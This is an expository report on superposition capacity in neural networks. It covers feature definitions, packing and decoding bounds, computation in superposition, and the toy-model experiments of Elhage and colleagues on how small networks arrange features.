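# How many features a language model stores at once: capacity results from toy models and tests on real models

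## What is being counted when a model is said to store features

In superposition, a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". A layer's dimensions are the separate numbers that make up its state. If every feature needed its own dimension, a layer of 768 numbers could hold at most 768 features. Superposition raises that limit by letting features share dimensions, but this sharing introduces some error whenever a later step reads a feature back.

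In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks that they trained on artificial data. The idea is older, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces its modern form to early work on word embeddings. It also connects the idea to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers long lists of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of measurements. It is much harder to establish whether large language models rely on superposition and how close they come to their capacity, partly because "how many features" can mean several different counts.

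### Tokens, activations and width

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of size V. The model first replaces each token with its row of the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector of m numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at each position in the text is the residual stream. Its values at a given layer are activations, and m is the layer's width.

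At the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into V scores, one per token. Each score is the dot product of the final vector with a direction belonging to that token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding ("tied" matrices), while others train two.

All four models below have a vocabulary far larger than their width. The figures for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B come from *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and those for the gpt-oss models come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

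| Model | Vocabulary size (V) | Width (m) | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 31 |
| gpt-oss (both sizes) | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, and these models have more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The vocabulary is also one of the few lists in a language model whose length is known in advance, so it is tempting to use it in place of a list of features.

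### Features as directions

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any of them. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it counts arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car as features just as it does cat and car. "Any property that people can understand" is too narrow, because a network might pick up a regularity in chemistry that no chemist has noticed. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Researchers have since continued to use the word in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions, entries in a learned dictionary and components of circuits as things that researchers call features, and a count of one of these need not match a count of another.

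Most work on superposition relies on the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature has a direction and the activation vector is a weighted sum of those directions:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here h is the activation vector, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its value on the current input. The number n counts every feature that has a direction in the layer. Only the step from values to activations is linear. Whether a text is in French may be a very complicated function of its tokens, and the hypothesis does not cover how earlier layers compute it.

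The hypothesis has decent support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites the success of linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and of steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the output in an intended way). But the review treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) reports that sums of a few directions fit language-model activations significantly better than they fit control data.

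In several models, the months of the year lie in order around a circle. One could count them as twelve directions or as a single two-dimensional feature. The geometry is consistent with both counts, so the number of features, n, is somewhat ambiguous even before any measurement.

### Interference and the two conditions for superposition

Suppose a later layer, or a researcher, wants the value of feature i. A decoder is any procedure that recovers feature values from activations. The simplest kind is linear: choose a probe direction bᵢ and take its dot product with h. The result splits into two parts:

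bᵢ·h = (bᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (bᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, where the sum runs over all j other than i

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap with the probe. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call interference positive when it inflates the reading and negative when it deflates it. A feature whose value is zero contributes nothing to the sum, however much its direction overlaps with the probe. Sparsity matters so much because if most features are zero on most inputs, most of the possible interference never occurs. Interference can also be useful when features tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, because the presence of one can help reconstruct the other.

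Feature directions can overlap without causing any error. Garg and colleagues give an example in a plane, with the "happy" direction at (1, 0) and the "cat" direction 60 degrees away at (1/2, √3/2). A probe for cat at (0, 2/√3) is perpendicular to the happy direction, and its dot product with the cat direction is exactly 1. A probe for happy at (1, −1/√3) works the same way. Both features are recovered exactly because a probe must be perpendicular to the other feature's direction but does not have to align with its own. This works for every feature at once only if the directions are linearly independent, which is impossible when the number of features n exceeds the number of dimensions m.

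A definition of superposition therefore has to test two things, geometry and recovery. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, supply one, and the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopts it. A set of features is in superposition if:

1. the direction of every feature in the set overlaps with the direction of at least one other (their dot product is not zero), and
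2. a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance ε.

R² measures recovery and equals one minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The second condition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε for every feature. Without it, a thousand random directions in a two-dimensional space would count as stored features. The two conditions also allow the cat and happy pair, where two features share two dimensions. Superposition in its usual sense also requires n to be larger than m.

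The first condition guards against the common mistake of treating polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as proof of superposition. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value that comes straight out of an elementwise nonlinear function. Superposition would make many neurons polysemantic, but so would a rotation. If two neurons store one feature each and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the two feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other and the layer stores no more than it did before.

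A neuron can also respond to more than one property without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network might use one neuron for two properties that usually occur together. It also describes a small network that multiplies x by y by working with x + y and x − y. Individual neurons in that network respond to both inputs, although the problem has only two dimensions and the network has more neurons than it needs. The post cites an attempt to label about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 automatically, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. This is good evidence that single neurons are hard to interpret, but it doesn't establish the cause or provide an estimate of n.

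### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition, in which a layer with a single dimension (m = 1) stores two features. The features are independent, and each takes the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The first has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so h = f₁ − f₂.

The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where the ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. There are four possible inputs.

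| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Decoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 |

The output is right in every row but the last, where the two features cancel and the layer looks empty. The decoder then misses each feature by 1, so the mean squared error per feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), and therefore

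R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

R² is about 0.89 if each feature is active on one input in ten, and about 0.99 if each is active on one input in a hundred. For any tolerance ε, the pair meets the recovery condition when p is at most ε/(1 + ε).

Now restrict the decoder to a straight line, an estimate of the form a·h + c. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the best slope is 1/2 and the best constant is p. The R² of the best line is the squared correlation between f₁ and h, which is

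[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

The probability p cancels, so making the features rarer does not help. f₁ is zero when h is −1 and nearly always zero when h is 0, but a sloping line cannot be zero at both points. With very rare features, the best line estimates f₁ at roughly one half when f₁ is present and roughly minus one half when only the other feature is present.

Sharing the dimension lowers the total error only when p is small enough. A dedicated code, which keeps only f₁ and always guesses zero for f₂, has a total error of p. The shared code has a total error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that guessing the average for f₂ is better than guessing zero. This reduces the dedicated code's error to p(1 − p) and moves the break-even point down to p = 1/3. Above p = 1/3, the ReLU decoder also has a higher error than the best straight-line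 decoder.

The number of features counted depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues define a "packing degree" as the number of features per dimension that a given class of decoders can recover to within a set tolerance. In this example, the packing degree is 2 when the decoder may use a ReLU and p is small, but 0 when the decoder must be linear and the tolerance is tighter than one half, even though the directions and inputs are the same. A linear probe that scores poorly on a real model is therefore weak evidence that the feature is missing.

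### Stored features and active features

All the error in the two-feature example comes from the one input where both features are active. The number of features a layer holds "at once" can therefore mean either n, the number of features that have a direction in the layer, or k, the number that are nonzero on one input at one position. A model processing a recipe might also store directions for medieval France, tax law and chess openings, which would count toward n but not k.

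An example with three features in a plane shows how readings can fail as k, the number of features active at once, rises while the stored count stays at three. Shi and colleagues place the feature directions 120 degrees apart and read each feature with a dot product followed by a ReLU. With one feature active, the readings are exact at any strength, because the active feature's overlaps with the other two directions are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. With two features active at strength 1, each reads as one half. With all three active at equal strength, the directions sum to zero, so no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features.

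The number of features stored, n, and the number active at once, k, are linked by how often features occur. If each feature is active with probability p, an average input has pn active features. For example, if a model stores 10,000 features and each occurs at one position in a thousand, about ten are active at a time. The layer width that suffices grows only with the logarithm of n, but at least in proportion to k.

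Claims also differ in whether they hold on average or for every input. R² is an average, so rare failures barely affect it. Garg and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring the error to stay under a tolerance on every input with at most k active features. By that standard, the ReLU code for two on-or-off features in one dimension passes for k = 1 but fails for k = 2, however rarely both are active together.

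### Sparse autoencoders and occupancy tests

The experimenter chooses the features in a toy model, but those in a trained language model have to be estimated, most commonly with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small, separate network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, an encoder computes a score for every dictionary entry, keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining score by its entry's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the sum match the original activations as closely as possible. For GPT-2 small, their dictionary had 50,257 entries, of which at most 32 could be active at any position. Zhang and colleagues chose the dictionary size to match the vocabulary and fixed the limit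 of 32 before training, so neither figure is a measurement of n or k.

A count of features shows how full a model is only when it is compared with the number the model could hold. This report uses "occupancy test", which is not an established term, for any measurement that compares the features found in a trained model with the capacity its width is said to offer. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, makes a measurement of this general type. He uses the embedding matrix as a proxy for how close to perpendicular a model's directions are, and from it estimates how many such directions the width can support.

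"Capacity" needs a definition as much as "feature" does. Shi and colleagues separate seven quantities that the literature calls capacity, including the ratio of features to dimensions, the share of a dimension that each feature gets, the width needed for linear recovery, and the number of distinguishable messages at finite precision. Here, capacity means the largest number of features a layer can hold under a stated decoder, error tolerance and distribution of inputs. Changing any of these three conditions changes the capacity, which is the denominator of an occupancy test.

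GPT-2 small has 65 tokens per dimension, so some token directions must overlap. This ratio does not show whether a decoder can recover the tokens from a vector that mixes several of them, or whether training arranged the directions better than chance would have. Testing the second requires a null model, a calculation of what the same measurement would show if the directions were random. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are already close to perpendicular, so small overlaps in a trained model may be due only to its width.

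## How many features fit in a given width: the mathematical results

A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but far more if the directions may overlap slightly. The number depends on how much overlap is allowed, and it can differ from the number of features a decoder can read. Capacity therefore has several mathematical answers, which can differ by orders of magnitude for the same layer.

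### Packing nearly perpendicular directions

Garg and colleagues use a standard random construction. Build each feature direction by tossing a coin for every coordinate and entering +1/√m or −1/√m. Every direction then has length 1, and the dot product of any two is an average of m random signs, most of which cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound on such averages, puts the chance of an overlap larger than μ at no more than 2·exp(−mμ²/2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair at all exceeds μ is below n²·exp(−mμ²/2). As long as that number is at most 1, some set of n directions must keep every overlap within μ. This works for n up to

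exp(mμ²/4)

The number of directions grows exponentially with the width m times the square of the tolerance, so doubling m squares the number of directions. A layer with m = 4,096 is guaranteed to have room for about 28,000 directions if no overlap may exceed 0.1, and for about 6 × 10¹⁷ if the limit is 0.2.

The Welch bound approaches the problem from the other side and asks how small the largest overlap can be. Put the dot products of all pairs of unit-length directions into an n-by-n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions live in m dimensions. The squares of m numbers that add up to n have the smallest sum when the numbers are all equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n²/m. This is also the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal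 leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the overlaps, and sharing that among the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries gives

largest overlap ≥ √( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, which is the overlap between directions 120 degrees apart. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study equiangular tight frames, the arrangements that meet the bound exactly. In these frames, every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount.

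The Welch bound doesn't limit n. At m = 4,096, it is 0.011 for 8,192 directions and 0.0156 for a million, and it never exceeds 1/√m, or 0.015625, for any number of directions. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√m, equal to that maximum, which will matter when the directions come from a real vocabulary.

Spacing feature directions far apart does not guarantee that the features can be recovered. The three directions in the plane are as far apart as they can be, but decoding still fails when all three features are active.

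Good spacing between feature directions isn't necessary either. Garg and colleagues take a set of nearly perpendicular directions and add the same long vector to each one. If the shared vector is three times as long as each original direction, any two of the new directions have a cosine of about 0.9. A linear decoder can still read the features, because its probes can be nearly perpendicular to the shared vector. Only the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction has to be small. However, the new directions are longer, and the width in the proof grows by a factor of 256. If the directions and probes must all have length close to 1, different features have to be nearly perpendicular. But without knowing anything about the probes, we can't determine how many features are readable from the overlaps among feature directions alone.

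### Counting distinguishable states

A layer's numbers have finite precision, and this gives a more basic limit. Shi and colleagues suppose that each coordinate lies between −R and R and that values count as different only if they are at least δ apart. The number of distinguishable states N then satisfies

log₂ N ≤ m·log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

With 256 levels per coordinate, 4,096 coordinates can carry at most 32,768 bits. Specifying which 50 of a million on/off features are active takes about 782 bits. By this count, 98 coordinates would be enough, or just one if its precision were unlimited.

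Nobody expects a network to work that way. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) compares a sum of directions with a plain list of the active features' index numbers. The list is very compact, but a small error in one index turns it into the index of an unrelated feature, whereas a small error in a sum of directions only shifts the readings a little. Such abrupt changes also make it hard to train a network by gradual adjustments. The counting bound is a true upper limit, but limits on what particular decoders can do with a sum of directions are more useful.

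### Sparse optimization

Suppose the decoder knows every feature direction, sees the activation vector h, and has to find the feature values. It has m equations and n unknowns, so when n exceeds m infinitely many sets of feature values fit. Basis pursuit chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which favours solutions with few nonzero entries. According to a classical result from 2006, which Garg and colleagues take as their starting point, there are matrices of feature directions for which this returns the exact values on every input with at most k active features, at a width of order

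k·log(n/k)

The matrix has to roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector, a condition called restricted isometry. This prevents two different inputs with k active features each from producing the same activations, because the matrix would then send their difference, a vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, to zero. Suitable random matrices meet the condition, but the three directions in the plane don't for k = 3.

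The growth rate is about what one would hope for, since specifying which k of n features are active also takes roughly k·log(n/k) bits. However, the decoder has to solve an optimization problem for each input, usually through many rounds of correction, which a single neuron in the next layer can't do. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement related iterative decoders, so a transformer might be able to decode this way, but the proof only shows that someone could build such a decoder into the weights.

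### One linear map that works on every input

A neuron computes one dot product and then applies a simple function to it. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed probe per feature to read that feature's value to within ε. This accuracy must hold on every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1.

The sufficient width follows from the packing argument. Use each feature's own direction as its probe, and choose directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k. At most k features are active, so the total interference is below ε. Putting μ = ε/k into the packing formula gives a width of order

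k²·log n / ε²

The k² comes from insisting that k small overlaps stay harmless even when they all push the same way.

It is harder to show that no other choice of directions and probes does much better. Proving that many directions in a small space must overlap is not enough, because of the construction with the shared vector. The proof instead uses the table M, whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ·wⱼ, the response of probe i to feature j. Its diagonal entries are within ε of 1, and its rank is at most m.

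Suppose some row i has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of them have the same sign. If the only active features are k features whose entries share a sign, the reading of feature i is off by more than ε, so the decoder fails. It remains to show that such a row exists whenever m is too small.

The first tool is Noga Alon's lower bound on the rank of matrices close to the identity. An r-by-r table with ones on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries below η must have rank of at least order log r / (η²·log(1/η)). Garg and colleagues set η to ε/k, up to a factor that depends on ε, and apply the bound to every group of r = n/(4k + 1) features. Applying it only to the whole table would guarantee just one interfering pair and lose the dependence on k. If m is below the bound for these groups, every group contains a pair in which one probe responds to the other feature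 by more than ε/k. With a million features and k = 50, these groups have about 5,000 features each.

Now draw a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. No group of r dots is free of lines. Turán's theorem, a classical result on how many lines a graph must have to avoid large empty groups, then requires at least n²/(2r) − n/2 lines. Every line stands for at least one large entry in the table, so some row has at least n/(2r) − 1/2 of them. With r = n/(4k + 1) this comes to exactly 2k, which is the row the argument needed. The width must therefore be at least of order

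(k²/log k)·log(n/k)

This matches the sufficient width up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed number k of simultaneously active features, the number of stored features can still grow exponentially with width, but a larger k requires more width.

The theorem holds only when the tolerance ε is larger than √5·k^(3/2)/√n. For k = 50 active features out of n = 1,000,000, ε must exceed 0.79, which is too loose to be of much interest. Garg and colleagues also prove a version for on/off features in which each probe has its own threshold and only has to classify its feature as present or absent. This version requires only that k be below √n, which is 1,000 in this example. It also applies to any probe accurate to within one half, since such a probe classifies its feature correctly with a threshold at one half.

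The same version shows that adding a ReLU and a bias does not change the growth rate. With two features in one dimension, the ReLU helped a lot, but only by improving the average score. It still failed when both features were active.

### Typical inputs

The worst inputs cause far more interference than typical ones. If a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, one feature's overlaps with the others follow roughly a bell curve with standard deviation 1/64, and the 50 largest all exceed 0.06. If exactly those 50 features are active at full strength, the probe for the chosen feature outputs more than 3, although that feature is absent. With 50 active features picked at random, the interference has a standard deviation of only √50/64, or 0.11. Almost none of the about 2⁷⁸² possible sets of 50 features resemble the worst-case set.

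Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove what this suggests. In their model every feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. The decoder takes each feature's dot product with the activations, subtracts a threshold roughly halfway between the readings expected for "off" and "on", and applies a ReLU. It succeeds if exactly the active features come out positive. For directions that form a tight frame (they cover the space evenly) with small overlaps, it succeeds with high probability as long as the expected number of active features is small compared with

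m/log n

The proof treats the interference on a feature as a sum of many small independent terms. Such a sum grows like √k, whereas a worst-case sum grows like k, and this difference reduces k² to k.

They also analyse the same decoder in the worst case. In an equiangular tight frame with more than m + 1 directions, all overlaps have the same size μ. With k features present, the reading for an absent feature can be as high as kμ, and the reading for a present one can be as low as 1 − (k − 1)μ. A threshold can separate the two only if kμ is less than 1 − (k − 1)μ. Since μ is close to 1/√m for large n, k can only reach about √m/2. At m = 4,096 and n = 1,000,000, the largest possible k is exactly 32, if such a frame exists at that size. For directions drawn at random, their guarantee of success covers only k up to order √(m/log n).

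Vompa reaches the same growth rate as the typical-case result without a ReLU, which shows that the gain comes from tolerating rare failures. His guarantee fixes the set of active features first and then draws the directions at random. Without noise, all n readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ)

He ran 40,000 trials for each of many combinations of 64 to 512 dimensions, 512 to 4,096 features and 2 to 24 active features. A bell-curve estimate of the failure rate, somewhat sharper than the formula, was close to the observed rate wherever failures were rare.

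Vompa's result assumes that which features are active doesn't depend on their directions, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues' model assumes that features occur independently of one another. In real text, related features occur together. A passage about chess activates many chess features at once, and if training has placed their directions close together, they will interfere more than the formulas predict. Prieto and colleagues found that training can also arrange such overlaps so that they help, which the average-case theorems don't cover either.

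An average-case result from Shi and colleagues sounds far more pessimistic. They show that when n uncorrelated features of equal variance are stored in m dimensions, any linear decoder has at least as much total squared error as one that reads m features perfectly and recovers nothing about the other n − m. The average R² can therefore be at most m/n, which is one half for two features in one dimension and 0.4 percent for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

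The two results are compatible because they measure error against different things. A feature that is on once in 20,000 inputs has a variance of 0.00005, while the interference on its reading has a variance of about 0.012, roughly 240 times larger, so the reading is worthless by R². But its typical error of 0.11 is small compared with the difference between 0 and 1, and a threshold between those values removes nearly all of the error.

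### A layer of 4,096 dimensions

The table describes a hypothetical layer of 4,096 dimensions that stores a million features, 50 of them active at a time. It uses natural logarithms and sets every unknown constant to 1.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Order of width | Width for n = 1,000,000 and k = 50 | Largest k at m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization | All | k·log(n/k) | 500 | 545 |
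| One linear map, with or without a threshold | All | k²·log n | 34,500 | 17 |
| One linear map, with or without a threshold | Typical | k·log n | 690 | 300 |

The layer is about eight times wider than the first standard requires and about eight times narrower than the second requires. The layer, features and inputs are the same in both rows. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues, again with its constant set to 1, is about 6,300, so the layer is too narrow by that bound too.

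The actual constants differ from 1, and they matter a good deal at this size. The explicit packing construction needs about 550,000 dimensions for a tolerance of one half, which is more than half the number of features. The typical-case capacities also shrink when the actual constants are used. With a tolerance of one half and a failure rate of 1 percent, Vompa's inequality guarantees 26 active features in 4,096 dimensions. The theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantees 16 at the same failure rate, and only if the overlaps are as small as the Welch bound permits. For random directions at this size, the largest overlaps are too big to meet the theorem's condition.

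A direct estimate is more favourable than these guarantees. The interference on an absent feature has a standard deviation of 0.11, so it has to reach about 4.5 standard deviations to cross a threshold of one half. If the interference follows a bell curve, that happens about three times in a million, or around three false alarms per input. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts this to about 0.03 false alarms per input, and the chance of missing any of the 50 active features stays below 1 percent. A simple threshold would then classify all million features correctly on about 97 percent of typical inputs. By this estimate, the layer can just about hold a million features with 50 active at once, provided that the directions are random and that which features are active doesn't depend on their directions.

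The required width depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many are stored. In the worst case, linear decoding needs 50% more width when the number of stored features grows from a million to a billion, but four times the width when the number of active features doubles.

### Storing features and computing new ones

So far the layer has only had to preserve values, but a network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog". Garg and colleagues point out that each neuron available for this in the next layer is just one linear probe. A layer may hold a million readable features, but a next layer of 4,096 neurons can't give each feature its own neuron.

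Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes more neurons than storing them. When few features are active at once, storing n′ features takes a width on the order of log n′, while computing n′ new ones takes at least on the order of √(n′·log n′) neurons.

The lower bound comes from counting bits. In a single architecture where each of n′ outputs is the logical AND of two inputs, the weights determine which pair each output uses. There are n′! ways to order the outputs, so the weights must hold about n′·log n′ bits. A network with a fixed number of m-by-m weight matrices and a few bits per weight holds about m² bits, so m² must be at least of order n′·log n′. With constants set to 1, a width of 4,096 allows roughly 1.2 million computed features, far fewer than the 6 × 10¹⁷ directions that fit at an overlap of 0.2. The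 paper also constructs a network that comes close to the bound, using about √n′·log n′ neurons when at most two inputs are active.

Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every ordering in the family. A single, specialised function may need much less. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that computes the AND of every pair of n on/off inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair recovers that pair's AND. For large n, this takes fewer neurons than there are inputs, although there are about n²/2 pairs. But n must be very large, because in one version of the result the width grows as the eighth power of log n, which Shi and colleagues calculate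 to be about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs, before any constants.

Errors also build up when one such step feeds the next. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two remedies. Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with error-correcting ones, which lets a network of width m imitate a circuit of width about m^(3/2). Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage and reach a circuit width close to m². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* attributes the difference to the interface between stages. Shi and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that the two constructions solve different tasks with different resources, so the difference between exact and approximate reading can't be the whole explanation.

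Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, make storage and computation easier to compare. They store on/off features along random directions and ask how wide the stored vector must be for a layer of threshold units to compute the AND of every pair. Each AND gets its own unit, so the number of neurons is no constraint. When k is very small compared with n, the required width is a constant times k·log n, and they find the constant exactly for four cases:

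| Requirement | Threshold midway between the target readings | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero | 16 | 4 |
| All outputs correct with probability approaching 1 | 8 | 2 |

The first requirement is stricter because the units share their inputs, so one misreading of a single feature can cause errors in many pairs at once. Such misreadings may be too rare to affect the probability that everything is right, but still produce enough errors to keep the expected number high.

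For k = 50 active features out of n = 1 million, their fuller formulas give between 9,300 and 14,200 dimensions. The same theory gives about 3,200 for units that each detect a single feature, using the best threshold, so computing all the pairs takes nearly three times the width of reading the features. The formulas describe a limit, so these figures are estimates. The gap closes as features become rarer, and in the limit both tasks need 2k·log n dimensions. What computing the pairs then requires beyond reading the features is mainly more units, about 500 billion for this layer.

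### From what fits to what training stores

Every theorem here starts from a matrix of directions chosen deliberately or drawn at random. Training instead adjusts the directions to reduce the model's prediction error, which may favour giving a common feature its own dimension, crowding several rare ones together, or dropping some altogether. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that researchers have nevertheless used a theoretical bound to estimate the capacity of superposition and to posit a critical width. Experiments are needed to test whether trained networks behave as the bound predicts, and the first ones used small networks with known features.

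A feature can be readable even if training didn't put it there. Hänni and colleagues proved that in a suitable one-layer network with random weights, a linear map can read the AND of every pair of inputs to within a small error. Anyone who knows the weights can write down this map. The network hasn't been trained, and nothing in it uses those ANDs.

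## What small trained networks show about capacity

With artificial data, the experimenter knows every feature and how often it occurs, and can check after training which ones a small network kept.

### A network that compresses and rebuilds a list

Elhage and colleagues used a network with a single bottleneck. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw n feature values. Each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
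2. Multiply this list x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. Column i is wᵢ, the direction of feature i, and the result h = Wx is the activation vector.
3. Take the dot product of h with every feature direction, add a constant bᵢ (the bias) to each result, and apply a ReLU. The output is x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).
4. Compute the loss Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and adjust W and b to reduce it.

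The network reads each feature along the same direction it uses to store it. Unlike the constructions of Garg and colleagues, it can't use separate probes to read features, so any overlap between two directions causes interference.

When a network has two dimensions and five features of unequal importance, the number of features it stores depends on how rare they are. If every feature is active on every input, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80 percent of the time, it stores the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network stores only the most important features, one for each dimension, however rare they are.

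The loss on inputs with one active feature explains most of this, because such inputs dominate the error when features are rare. If the active feature has strength 1, the loss summed over all choices of that feature is

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second is the cost of interference. The ReLU removes negative overlaps at no cost, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive ones too. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign add to the loss, and storing more features than there are dimensions never pays.

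Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with only one dimension to store two features, using ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance. Depending on the combination, the networks dropped the extra feature, stored it opposite the other one, or gave it the dimension to itself. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

Comparing the costs of two arrangements shows roughly where one boundary lies. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second a smaller importance I. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Storing the two in opposite directions costs nothing unless both are active. Each reading then falls short by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so the expected cost is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is cheaper when

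p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

Two equally important features should share a dimension if each is active less than about 57 percent of the time. If the second is a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 16 percent. The threshold was one third for the on/off features in the earlier example, so it also depends on how feature strengths vary.

These three outcomes don't cover every case. Shi and colleagues describe a comment, published with the original paper, in which Tom McGrath works out the exact loss for a version without a bias. When both features are common and important, both weights can settle near 1/√2, so the layer stores a blend of the features.

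### Shares of a dimension

To study the geometry alone, Elhage and colleagues made all features equally important and equally rare, with n = 400 and m = 30. They expected the number of stored features to rise smoothly as the features became rarer. Instead, it stayed at two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity. To find out why, they measured what share of a dimension each feature gets, a quantity they call feature dimensionality:

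Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature perpendicular to all others scores 1. The score falls as other directions overlap with it.

In a pair of opposite directions of length 1, each feature has a squared overlap of 1 with itself and 1 with its partner, so its share is 1/2. In a pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with squared overlaps of 0.095 each, and two more at 144 degrees, with squared overlaps of 0.655 each. Adding the feature's overlap of 1 with itself gives a total of 2.5, so its share is 1/2.5, or 2/5.

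Elhage and colleagues plotted each feature's share of a dimension, and the points clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a particular geometric arrangement of features.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

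Larger layers contain many of these shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes don't interfere with each other. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and a separate pair. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, whereas an even division would give every feature 3/5. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this neatness was specific to their model.

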